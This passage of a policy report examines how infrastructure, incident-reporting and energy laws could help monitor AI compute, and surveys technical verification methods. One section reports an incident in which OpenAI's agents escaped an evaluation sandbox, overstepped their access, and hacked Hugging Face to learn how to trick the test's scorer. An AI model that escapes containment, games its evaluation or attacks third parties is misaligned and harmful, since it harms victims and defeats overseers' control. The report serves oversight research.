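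Amendments passed in 2024, which the government has brought into force in stages, extend the Act to major cloud and data center companies. The test is whether losing the service would disrupt a large number of organisations in Singapore. The Act's purpose is still to keep services running.

The amendments also create a category called "entities of special cybersecurity interest", which can include an organisation whose computers hold sensitive information, even if the public would never notice an outage. A developer storing the weights of a frontier model in Singapore might qualify, because a thief who copied them could do serious harm. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity could then require the developer to provide information and report certain incidents, though these powers would still concern the security of the developer's computers.

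### The unfinished US rule

The US has the narrowest of these regimes. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires incident reports but creates no register of facilities. According to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), companies must report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The Act applies to companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, but CISA has to write a rule that defines which companies in those sectors it covers.

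CISA's 2024 proposal would cover any company in those sectors that is too big to count as a small business, plus certain smaller ones, such as those that supply computing services to the federal government. The largest compute providers would be covered either way. But CISA has since asked whether it should change the size test and whether it needs specific criteria for cloud providers, according to PolicyRisk's *CISA Hosts Cyber Snitch Sessions for Infra Bigwigs*. If it dropped the size test without adding cloud criteria, some newer AI cloud companies might not have to report anything.

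Congress wanted the final CIRCIA rule by fall 2025, but CISA later aimed for May 2026 and then September. On September 4, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) described the rule as still taking shape after public meetings in June. Companies do not have to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect.

CISA also has little power to check what companies tell it. If it suspects that a company has concealed an incident, it can ask for information, issue a subpoena and go to court to enforce the subpoena, but the Act doesn't let it inspect a data center. Congress prohibited federal, state and local governments from using information they get solely from a CIRCIA report to regulate the company that sent it, with a narrow exception for companies that use the same report to satisfy another regulator. CISA therefore couldn't turn these reports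 into a system for overseeing AI without a new law.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and the incident is a good test case for all these laws. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a server for fetching software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access.

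The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They uploaded a dataset that ran malicious code when Hugging Face's computers processed it, and they used stolen passwords and keys to spread through its systems over a weekend. About 700 agents took part (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

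The two companies found out at different times, which affects the deadlines:

- July 11–13: the attack was at its most intense.
- July 16: Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion "earlier this week".
- July 17: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible.
- July 19: an internal alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity.
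- July 20: OpenAI found evidence that its agents were behind the attack.
- July 21: OpenAI said so publicly.

Neither company's July statement names the data center that ran the agents. Its operator would probably have had nothing to report under any of the four laws, because the power stayed on, the chips worked and the customer got the computing it had ordered. The operator might have noticed unusual traffic leaving the building, but these laws don't clearly require it to report an attack on someone else that leaves its own service unharmed.

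The next table assumes that Hugging Face became aware of the breach on July 13 and OpenAI on July 20. It also treats the UK bill and CISA's proposed rule as if they had been in force.

| Law | Would Hugging Face have had to report? | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Probably: warning by July 14, notification by July 16, final report by August 16 | Only if the incident seriously harmed its own business or services: July 21, July 23 and August 23 |
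| UK bill | Possibly, as a cloud provider: July 14 and July 16 | Possibly, for harm to its own services: July 21 and July 23 |
| Australia's Act | Only for critical facilities in Australia: 12 or 72 hours | Only for critical facilities in Australia: 12 or 72 hours |
| CIRCIA | Probably, if large enough: July 16 | Arguably, for the damage to its own network: July 23 |

Hugging Face has the clearer duty because these laws mostly require victims to report. CIRCIA, for instance, covers companies that "become victims of cybersecurity incidents" (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The attacker was an AI agent, but the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) concludes that the victim's duties are the same as for an attack by people.

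OpenAI was also a victim, because its agents had broken into parts of its own research network. If it counts as a cloud provider under NIS2, it might have had to report the incident because the investigation cost it more than €500,000, or because the intrusion could have severely disrupted its own operations. The damage to Hugging Face would not have required OpenAI to report, because a company reports incidents that affect its own services. The result would probably be similar under CIRCIA.

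### What the reports would have said

Under NIS2, Hugging Face would have had to state in its first warning whether it suspected a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. The notification two days later would have added the severity, the impact and any technical traces of the attacker. The final report would have described the likely cause and what the company had done about it. A CIRCIA report would describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the attacker exploited and anything known about who was responsible.

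On July 16, however, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company still didn't know which model had powered the attack. It could have given regulators a good description of the break-in, but no information about the computer it came from. They would have learned the source only after OpenAI investigated its own systems.

Few companies could run hundreds of highly capable hacking agents at once. After the first report, a regulator with a list of frontier clusters could have called each of these companies on July 16 and asked it to check. OpenAI might then have found the evidence a few days sooner. But the agents could have been running on a rented cluster or using a model that anyone can download, so the companies might have found nothing.

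OpenAI's final report would have revealed more, because to explain the cause, OpenAI would have had to describe how its agents escaped and probably which models they used. OpenAI published a 37-page account on August 26, three days after the NIS2 deadline in the table. It includes much of this information, but OpenAI chose what to put in it. Forlini notes that the account leaves out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which a regulator might have demanded.

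The time limits run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI has admitted that it missed some early signs, so a regulator could also have argued that its deadline began earlier. But these laws generally don't treat a company as aware of something it merely should have noticed, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly could get more time to report what they do.

### The laws written for AI

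AI laws didn't clearly require OpenAI to report either. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of incident didn't apply because they require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think this greater risk is especially hard to prove when nobody was hurt.

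California's AI law excludes tests designed to bring out the deceptive behavior. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, so Arnold and Llerena think this part of the definition is arguably satisfied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

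The EU's AI Act has a better starting point, because it requires the company that provides the model to report serious incidents. But HSF Kramer considers it uncertain whether the consequences at Hugging Face were serious enough to require a report.

### The case for using these powers

Countries with critical infrastructure laws already have much of what they need to monitor data centers. NIS2 authorities have inspectors, access to asset inventories and the power to impose large fines. If the UK bill passes, Ofcom will have a list of every significant data center in the country. Adding a question about chip types and numbers would cost far less than creating a new agency.

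Some of the questions a monitor would ask also have a legitimate security purpose. NIS2 requires companies to take precautions that reflect the likelihood and severity of an incident, including its effects on society. A thief who stole a frontier model could use it without the developer's safeguards, so a site that stores one needs more protection than a site that stores shopping records. To decide how much more, a regulator has to know which sites hold such models and roughly how large their clusters are. It could seek this information today under a slightly broad reading of the law.

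The July breach provides a second reason. NIS2 requires companies to prevent or limit the effects of incidents on their own services and on others. After the Hugging Face incident, no developer can claim that an escaping agent is unforeseeable. A regulator could plausibly require a covered developer to isolate its test machines properly and monitor the traffic leaving them.

This argument works for harms done over a network, such as an AI agent hacking other people's computers, because cybersecurity law exists to prevent them. A regulator could not use the argument to ask whether a model can help make a biological weapon or has learned to deceive its developer.

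### The case against

The first objection is legal. NIS2 requires companies to answer questions so that an authority can supervise their security. If inspectors used that power to collect customers' names and training plans for an AI regulator, companies could reasonably argue that the stated purpose was false. A court might then restrict the inspectors' ordinary work too. In the US, CIRCIA's ban on regulatory use rules out much of this use of security information.

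Security inspectors know about firewalls, backups and locked doors, but few have experience training frontier models. OpenAI has that experience, yet it failed to notice for a week that hundreds of its agents had broken into another company. An inspector who visited once a year would have almost no chance of catching something similar. Inspectors could still count chips, check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, and confirm that someone is reading the alerts.

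The most serious practical objection is that companies could become less open about incidents if their reports might be used to investigate their AI models. Hugging Face described its breach in detail within days, which helped other companies protect themselves. A company that expected its report to lead to such an investigation would have lawyers write it and would disclose as little as possible. It might also decide that a borderline event didn't count as an incident. NIS2 partly addresses this problem by providing that reporting doesn't itself increase a company's liability. Arnold and Llerena suggest further protections, including strict confidentiality and a short first notice, with details to follow after the emergency.

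Aviation has dealt with the same problem by having one agency collect reports and another enforce the rules. In the US, pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them for enforcement unless they involve an accident or a crime.

The objection about trust applies much less to registers than to incident reports. A company may be embarrassed that an AI agent escaped, but it has no similar reason to hide how many chips it owns, which it may already have told its investors. A government could safely add chip counts and large tenants to a register while keeping the current protections for incident reports.

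### A duty to report outgoing harm

Legislators could also change the definition of an incident so that a company must report when software under its control breaks into someone else's systems, even if its own services are unaffected. Singapore's definition already treats such an attack as one incident involving both computers. The duty should fall on whoever controls the workload, usually the developer, because a landlord or cloud company often can't see enough to tell whether an incident has occurred. The reports should also go to a body that understands AI, such as the EU's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute.

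In July, this duty would have required OpenAI to send a first warning within 24 hours of finding the evidence, which meant by July 21, the day it told the public anyway. The duty would matter more for companies that prefer to keep quiet. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed that their models escaped containment, and that officials in Sacramento and Washington don't know how often it has happened elsewhere.

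## Energy and environmental reporting

Energy regulators may soon know more than any other officials about the location and size of data centers. Legislators worried about electricity bills and water supplies have created reporting duties faster in this field than in any other. These duties also avoid several gaps in the laws on exports, telecommunications and security. A company, including a developer that owns its cluster, has to report its electricity use whether or not it sells abroad, carries messages, has customers or has suffered an attack.

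### Who reports, and to whom

| Measure | Who reports, and above what size | To whom | What they report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive and 2024 regulation (in force) | Data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | European database | Energy, water, waste heat, server capacity, data traffic | Each member state sets its own |
| California AB 1577 (from January 2027) | Operators of data centers of 10 MW or more | California Energy Commission | Address, floor area, peak load, energy use, capacity of computing equipment | None in the statute |
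| Virginia budget provisions (2026) | Electricity and water suppliers, with no size limit | State Corporation Commission | Contracted load, water use, generator permits | Not specified |
| Texas audit (2026) | Projects seeking 25 MW or more from the grid | ERCOT, the grid operator | More than 250 answers, including on ownership | Case by case |
| US pilot surveys (2026) | 196 companies in three regions | Energy Information Administration (EIA) | Electricity, site characteristics, server metrics, cooling | None, voluntary |
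| US annual survey, Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Data centers with at least 1 MW of computing equipment | EIA | Energy use and related characteristics | Not yet stated |
| H.R. 9183 (bill) | AI data centers above 50 MW | Environmental Protection Agency | All environmental impacts | Fine of no set amount, after six months' delay |

The EU has the lowest size threshold for reporting. Its 2023 directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, and a Commission regulation of March 2024 lists what other data centers above the threshold must report each year. The reported server capacity is of limited use for monitoring AI because it comes from a benchmark that tests ordinary processors, memory and storage, not GPUs. The reported traffic might give a rough hint about whether a cluster is training a model or serving users, but text uses very little bandwidth, so even a busy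 chatbot may produce less traffic than a small video service.

California's governor signed AB 1577 on September 21, 2026. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026), an operator must give the site's address, floor area and expected peak demand when the site first receives power. Each year it must then report energy use, maximum load and the installed capacity of its computing equipment, normally broken down by month. The law defines the operator as whoever runs the whole facility from day to day, "regardless of the individual parties that may rent or host equipment", so in a colocation building the landlord reports rather than the tenants.

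An earlier version of the bill would have covered sites of 500 kilowatts. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) objected that this would include mid-sized businesses, health care facilities and government offices, and suggested 10 megawatts instead. Legislators also dropped water use from the bill, although National Law Review still lists it among the law's subjects. According to Mondaq, the law gives the Energy Commission no deadline for setting up the reporting process. Publicly owned facilities are exempt, which would probably include CalCompute if the state builds it.

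Virginia collects information about data centers from their electricity and water suppliers. According to National Law Review, the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, must publish a yearly report that combines all electricity contracts with data centers. From January 2027, water utilities must also report how much they supply to data centers each month. Suppliers have little reason to understate their sales, so their records are a good check on an operator's claims. But those records don't cover power that a site generates for itself, and water use is a poor guide to computing. According to Mondaq, for example, most data centers now under construction in California reuse the same cooling water in a closed loop.

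Texas had more leverage than California because developers needed the state's approval to get power. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for large data centers seeking to join the grid until regulators had audited them. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that ERCOT, the grid operator, surveyed 247 projects of at least 75 megawatts and 214 between 25 and 75, and asked who controlled each one. Developers had ignored the state's earlier surveys on water, and the state hadn't said what it would do to a company that refused to answer this one. Still, 95% of the projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). California can't count on the same cooperation from a data center that already has its connection and faces no stated penalty.

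### The federal survey

In March 2026, the EIA (2026) began voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, asking each company about at least one data center. The same day, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a letter urging the agency to make annual reporting compulsory for data centers and other large users. The EIA (2026) replied in April that it planned to do so after a second round of pilots in at least three more states.

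The agency published its proposal on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours. BIS's 2024 proposal for reporting AI clusters would have taken each company roughly 333 hours a year. The EIA wants to start the survey in 2027, but comments remain open until January 26 and the White House budget office must still approve the form. The notice doesn't list the survey's questions or specify whether companies must answer.

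The EIA can almost certainly require data center owners to answer its surveys. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets it demand information from businesses engaged in "major energy consumption", and a company that ignores a compulsory survey can face a civil penalty of more than $10,000 a day. The owner of a large data center could afford that penalty if they badly wanted to keep something secret.

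Congress also passed a large energy permitting bill at the start of December and sent it to the president, according to *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026). The bill would make the EIA add computing loads to Form 861, its annual survey of electric utilities, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The same article describes a register to which utilities in PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and 12 other states, would report customers using at least 50 megawatts. If both measures take effect, the government could compare a utility's account of a site with the operator's. However, each would name the utility's customer, which may be a landlord.

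H.R. 9183 is the only measure in the table that singles out AI. It covers facilities, or connected groups of them, that house equipment for training, inference or deployment, according to Broadband Breakfast. Operators would have to decide whether their sites qualified, which would help the government identify AI facilities in a way that electricity figures alone cannot. The agency would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information. But the bill was still in committee in late November, with only weeks left in this Congress.

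### From megawatts to chips

A monitor can turn a site's power capacity into a rough number of chips:

number of chips = site power in kilowatts ÷ kilowatts per chip, including cooling

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. A 10-megawatt site could therefore power about 7,100 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and take 405 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

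By NVIDIA's ratio, the same site could hold 4,000 Rubins, at 2.5 kilowatts each. They would finish the run in 181 days in a 16-bit format, or 41 days in an 8-bit one. The table shows the same calculation for other size limits.

| Size limit | H100 chips | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP, 16-bit | Rubin chips | Days, 16-bit | Days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 710 | 4,050 | 400 | 1,810 | 413 |
| 10 MW | 7,100 | 405 | 4,000 | 181 | 41 |
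| 50 MW | 36,000 | 81 | 20,000 | 36 | 8 |
| 100 MW | 71,000 | 41 | 40,000 | 18 | 4 |

The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on who pays for grid upgrades, uses a threshold of 100 megawatts. The House passed the bill in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it. The same threshold would be too high in a reporting law meant for monitoring frontier AI, because a 99-megawatt site could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under three weeks without having to report. The 50-megawatt threshold in H.R. 9183 has nearly the same problem, since a site just below it could complete the same run in about five weeks.

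California's 10-megawatt threshold would have looked unnecessarily low when the H100 was the standard chip, because a site that size would have needed more than a year to train a frontier model, and developers would rarely wait that long. With Rubin chips, the threshold looks about right. The EIA's 1-megawatt threshold would include many sites that could not train a frontier model, but the reporting burden is small, at less than nine hours a year. A low threshold also makes it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster among several small sites.

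Existing sites suggest how much the choice of reporting threshold matters. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* describes a Harvard-led study of 403 sites that serve the largest cloud and internet companies. Their median capacity was 36 megawatts, so a rule requiring reports only from sites of at least 50 megawatts would have missed more than half of them. In Texas, a 75-megawatt threshold would leave out 214 of the 461 projects in the audit. Many of these sites have nothing to do with frontier AI, and new AI campuses are often far larger, but a monitor can't tell which small sites matter without knowing they exist.

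Annual energy use provides another check. At 40% utilisation, a 10²⁶ FLOP run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours on H100s, 43 on Rubins in a 16-bit format and 10 on Rubins in an 8-bit format, whatever the size of the site. Even at perfect utilisation, the 8-bit run would need about 4 gigawatt-hours. A site that reported 3 gigawatt-hours for the year could therefore not have completed the run on Rubins, unless it used a format with fewer than 8 bits. This check rules out only small sites, because a 100-megawatt campus running all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 20 of the 16-bit runs.

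All these calculations depend on which power figure the operator reports. Developers often request far more power than they will use. Texas Public Radio reports that large customers in Texas had requested 474 gigawatts by late July, more than five times the record demand on the state's grid. California will collect the amount originally requested, the maximum load, and the capacity of the installed equipment. A monitor should trust the last two much more than the first.

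### What a power figure leaves out

Fifty megawatts could supply 20,000 Rubins or a very large number of ordinary web servers, and floor space can help distinguish the two. The first section's example of 25,000 Rubins needs about 63 megawatts and fits in 350 racks, or about 180 kilowatts per rack. A rack of ordinary servers often draws around 10 kilowatts, so a conventional site with the same demand would need about 6,300 racks. California will collect both the capacity of the computing equipment and the floor area it occupies. Officials could probably identify the sites full of AI chips by dividing capacity by floor area, although a half-empty hall would give a misleading result.

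Power figures also don't show which chip model a site uses. With Rubins, a 100-megawatt site has more than twice the computing capacity it would have with H100s. Not knowing the chip model can therefore throw off an estimate by more than the typical error in Epoch AI's satellite method. No measure in the table clearly requires operators to name their AI chips. The EIA asked about "server metrics" in its pilots, and it could include a question about chip models in the annual survey if it decided it needed one to explain energy use.

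Distinguishing training from serving users is even harder. Demand for a chatbot varies with the time of day, while a training run can keep thousands of chips busy around the clock. But a monthly electricity total doesn't show either pattern, and it could include both uses, since a 100-megawatt Rubin site could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 18 days and serve customers for the rest of the month.

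The California Chamber of Commerce nevertheless told legislators that the AB 1577 data could reveal "workload characteristics". That seems exaggerated, because the figures the law requires could suggest how heavily an operator uses a site but not what for. The warning would be more reasonable if officials wanted hourly readings. Utilities have meter data this detailed, but the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications notes that state law generally forbids them to share it without the customer's consent. They can disclose it if state or federal law or the state's utility regulator orders them to.

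A building with one electricity meter can also have many users. A 100-megawatt building might have one developer training one model, or 50 tenants using 2 megawatts each. AB 1577 doesn't require the operator to list its tenants, and the Texas questions on ownership cover who controls the project, not who will rent its servers.

### What outsiders can estimate

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power. Outside researchers can count the cooling units in a satellite image, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work back to the power of the machines inside. If a company announcement or news report identifies the chip model, they can also estimate the number of chips from the power figure.

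The air pollution permits that backup generators need give a second estimate of a site's power demand, because they usually list the generators' number and size. If a permit lists 44 generators of 2.5 megawatts each and four are spares, the other 40 can supply 100 megawatts, which is probably about what the site needs. The estimate will be too low if the developer decides that a training cluster can tolerate a blackout and installs generators for only part of it.

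Epoch AI's estimates are typically off by a factor of up to 1.4, so when it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is usually between 71 and 140 megawatts, or between 29,000 and 56,000 Rubins. Official figures for installed equipment would remove most of this uncertainty. They would add even more information about the smaller sites that Epoch often misses, but for the largest campuses they would often confirm what Epoch already knew.

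The Harvard-led researchers began with 675 possible sites from a commercial database and confirmed 403 using satellite images and maps of building footprints. They multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed level of use. This gave an estimate of 82 terawatt-hours, with a range of 68 to 99 according to TechRadar's *So much for green AI*. At an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, the 403 sites would have used about 141 terawatt-hours if they had run at full power all year, so the central estimate implies that they ran at about 58% of capacity, and the range implies 48% to 70%. Meter readings would show the actual level, but Tom's Hardware notes that nobody officially counts how much electricity these sites draw from the grid. The study leaves out data centers that run on their own off-grid gas plants.

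In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate data centers' national electricity use from planned shipments of computing equipment, the power each device needs and simulations of cooling systems, without looking at buildings. They forecast that data centers will use 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity in 2030. This approach accounts for chip types better than satellite images do because it starts with the equipment, but it can't show that a particular developer has assembled 40,000 chips in one place.

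Official reports and outside estimates would be most valuable together. An operator that declared 40 megawatts but had cooling for 100 would have to explain the difference, and the regulator could ask for utility records. This comparison requires somebody to have both figures for the same site.

### Who may see the data

Most of these laws prevent the public from making the comparison. California will publish its data only in anonymous, combined form. The EU directive calls for operators to publish much of their information, except trade secrets, but the 2024 regulation keeps reports on individual sites confidential and provides for published totals by country and for the EU. In Texas, ERCOT let developers choose whether to make their answers public. KEDT reports that only six of more than 400 projects had agreed by December 3. ERCOT thought developers were worried about revealing their exact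 locations and promised to identify locations only by county.

Combined figures are of little use for monitoring. If California reported that its data centers had 3,000 megawatts of computing equipment in total, nobody could tell from that figure whether one of them was a new frontier cluster. Researchers could use the total to check how complete their own lists were, as long as they could separate AI sites from ordinary ones.

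A security agency would usually need the individual records, but these would be almost impossible to get from the EIA's proposed survey. The EIA plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which generally lets it use identifiable answers only for statistics. It couldn't give BIS a list of large sites for export enforcement or an AI investigation without the companies' consent, and an official who knowingly did so could go to prison. The protection is useful because companies answer a statistical survey more honestly when they know that regulators won't see their answers.

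The EIA can share confidential records for some kinds of research. A Federal Register notice describes the security agreements the agency requires from people who use them for "evidence building". A government economist might therefore be able to estimate the country's total AI computing capacity, but couldn't pass on the address of an unfamiliar 80-megawatt site.

The statistical law doesn't protect answers to Form 861, which the EIA collects under the 1974 Act. The EIA publishes most of the answers and must give company data to other federal agencies that request it for official use. If the new permitting bill puts individual data centers on that form, BIS could get a list of sites from the utilities' answers, even though it couldn't see the operators' answers to Form EIA-872. It could then send its own questions to companies it hadn't known about, as long as the Defense Production Act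 was still in force.

California's position is less clear. AB 1577 forbids the Energy Commission to disclose "energy consumption data for a specific data center customer". This could mean a tenant of the data center, but earlier drafts said "utility customer", which suggests legislators meant the data center itself. The ban makes no explicit exception for security agencies, but it doesn't override disclosure duties in other laws, so a valid federal subpoena would probably still compel disclosure. Sharing the data voluntarily would be much riskier for the commission.

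In the EU, the Commission runs both the energy database and the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for large models. The confidentiality clause clearly prevents publication, but may or may not prevent energy officials from sharing a site's record with the AI Office. If they can share it, the AI Office would see the size of the building's electricity supply and the name of its operator, but would still have to ask a developer which models it had trained there.

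## Learning what the chips are computing

An energy record can identify a site's operator and suggest how many chips the site powers, but those chips could be doing several different jobs. A developer might use the same cluster to train a new model one week, run experiments to improve the next model a week later, and then answer customers' questions.

A law may apply to some computing jobs and not others. A training run above 10²⁵ FLOP triggers the EU's extra duties for large models, while serving customers with an existing model doesn't count toward that threshold. Similarly, under an agreement to slow AI development, a monitor that counted only chips or megawatts couldn't tell which of two companies with identical clusters had complied.

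It is hard to learn what chips are computing because training and serving both consist of simple arithmetic at the chip level, as Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Regulators have mostly dealt with this by asking the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari's 2026 survey, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check them.

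An outsider could check such figures by auditing the operator's logs, measuring the chips' power or network traffic, repeating a sample of the work, or using features built into the chips. These methods differ in what they prove, how soon they could be ready and whom the monitor has to trust.

### Auditing the logs

Every large operator already keeps some record of its jobs, because engineers have to schedule them and cloud companies have to bill for them. An auditor could use these records for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator adds up the chip-hours it can show went to permitted work and subtracts them from the total available. If too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run, the auditor doesn't have to search for one.

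An operator may have to account for nearly all of a site's chip-hours to rule out a large run. In 90 days, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips can perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format. To rule out a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP, its operator would have to account for more than 80% of the chip-hours, or more than 95% in an 8-bit format.

The computation recorded in a log may also differ from what the chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor would need to understand the developer's software to decide whether the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP was ordinary waste.

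Cloud billing records are more trustworthy than most logs, because the customer will complain if they overstate usage and the provider loses money if they understate it. But when a developer owns the cluster, the auditor has to rely on the developer's own log.

An inspector who could read the code running on the chips would learn much more. Scher and Thiergart point out that reading code requires no new device, so access can substitute for technology. But developers are especially reluctant to show anyone their code.

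### Measuring power and network traffic

Training a model and serving it to users produce different patterns of chip use. A training run keeps its chips busy around the clock. A chatbot's chips work hard while processing a question, then usually draw less power while generating the answer, because memory becomes the bottleneck. Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing system identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

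That figure is less impressive when training runs are rare. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds. It would correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. A cloud company could call its customers to find out which flags were correct, but a regulator would find this harder. Ansari also found no systematic test against operators trying to mislead the classifier, and no published estimate of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

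*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) addresses both problems on a small scale. Kimpson measured current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable, so the method doesn't require access to the chip's software. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of GPU activity, including idling, training and inference, then built a detector using only the permitted activities, idling and inference, to flag anything that looked unfamiliar.

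The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, a 40,000-chip site with a detector on every chip would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to combine readings from many chips before alerting inspectors.

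The detector also depends on the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, so anyone would notice the mistake. A corrupt recording is more dangerous, because the detector can miss hidden training without raising any alarm during permitted work.

To get a recording that both sides can trust, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector read the code while instruments record the chips' activity. The inspector would then rely on the instruments alone until the activity changed significantly. They think this is highly feasible with less than two years of development. The inspector might have to return often, though, because frontier developers constantly change their software.

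Another option is to restrict the network so that large training runs become impractical. Chips training one model together have to exchange large updates, while chips running a model to answer questions need little more than text going in and out. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a cluster into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the arrangement without seeing any code.

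By one estimate, limits on data transfer would take less than a year to develop. They could prevent a company from offering services that move a lot of data, such as video generation, and advances in training methods could make them ineffective. They are also much more intrusive than monitoring, because the owner would have to give up the ability to train large models on that cluster. An agency that only had the power to ask questions couldn't impose them.

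### Repeating a sample of the work

A verifier can test a developer's account of a training run by repeating small parts of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, along with the data, settings and random numbers that it used.
2. The verifier chooses some of the intervals between saved copies.
3. A separate data center starts from the earlier copy, repeats the training steps and checks that the result matches the later one.

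A fairly small sample can be enough. If 1% of the intervals in a log were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Repeating the work can also confirm what data the developer used and how it designed the model, which a power reading can't show. But repeating the work proves only that the declared work took place, so the operator would still need compute accounting to show that its other chips weren't doing something else.

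The developer has to trust that the separate data center won't leak the model, and the verifier has to trust that its results haven't been falsified. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as moderately feasible, with one to five years of development. Ansari says no system can yet do this for frontier training runs without excessive cost.

Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a trusted data center. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the confidential inputs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that proves which model produced a given reply. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU capacity as running the model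 normally.

A service that uses 1,000 chips would therefore need about 72,000 more to prove every reply. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only about 7% to its computing needs, so spot checks might be practical. They would help a regulator confirm that a company was serving the same model it had submitted for testing. They wouldn't show what the company's other chips were doing. Ansari also cites earlier researchers who considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for checking large training runs.

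### Evidence from the hardware

Some AI chips can already produce signed statements about the software they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. A checker sends the chip a one-time challenge, and the chip returns a signed report. The checker verifies the signature and compares the report with the approved software.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system that uses this exchange to protect models. A customer's computer receives the key to decrypt a model only if its report meets the developer's conditions. An important weakness is that the monitor can't tell from a valid signature whether somebody has stolen the chip's key, so it has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of every chip.

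Attestation could let a developer prove that it had run a certain safety test, or that a training run had stayed below a compute limit, without revealing the model. Frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs, but in April 2026 Ansari wrote that the existing technology on GPUs didn't yet support jobs that use several.

Chips could also count their own operations. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, so Ansari thinks they would be useful only if companies cooperate. Researchers have proposed a more secure design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a second processor monitors the AI chip from inside a sealed enclosure. Opening the enclosure erases the secret keys or disables the chip.

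The second processor could record how much computation the chip did, or compare the chip's memory with the job in the operator's log. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years. Ansari cites a longer estimate for on-chip mechanisms in general, which is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become common enough.

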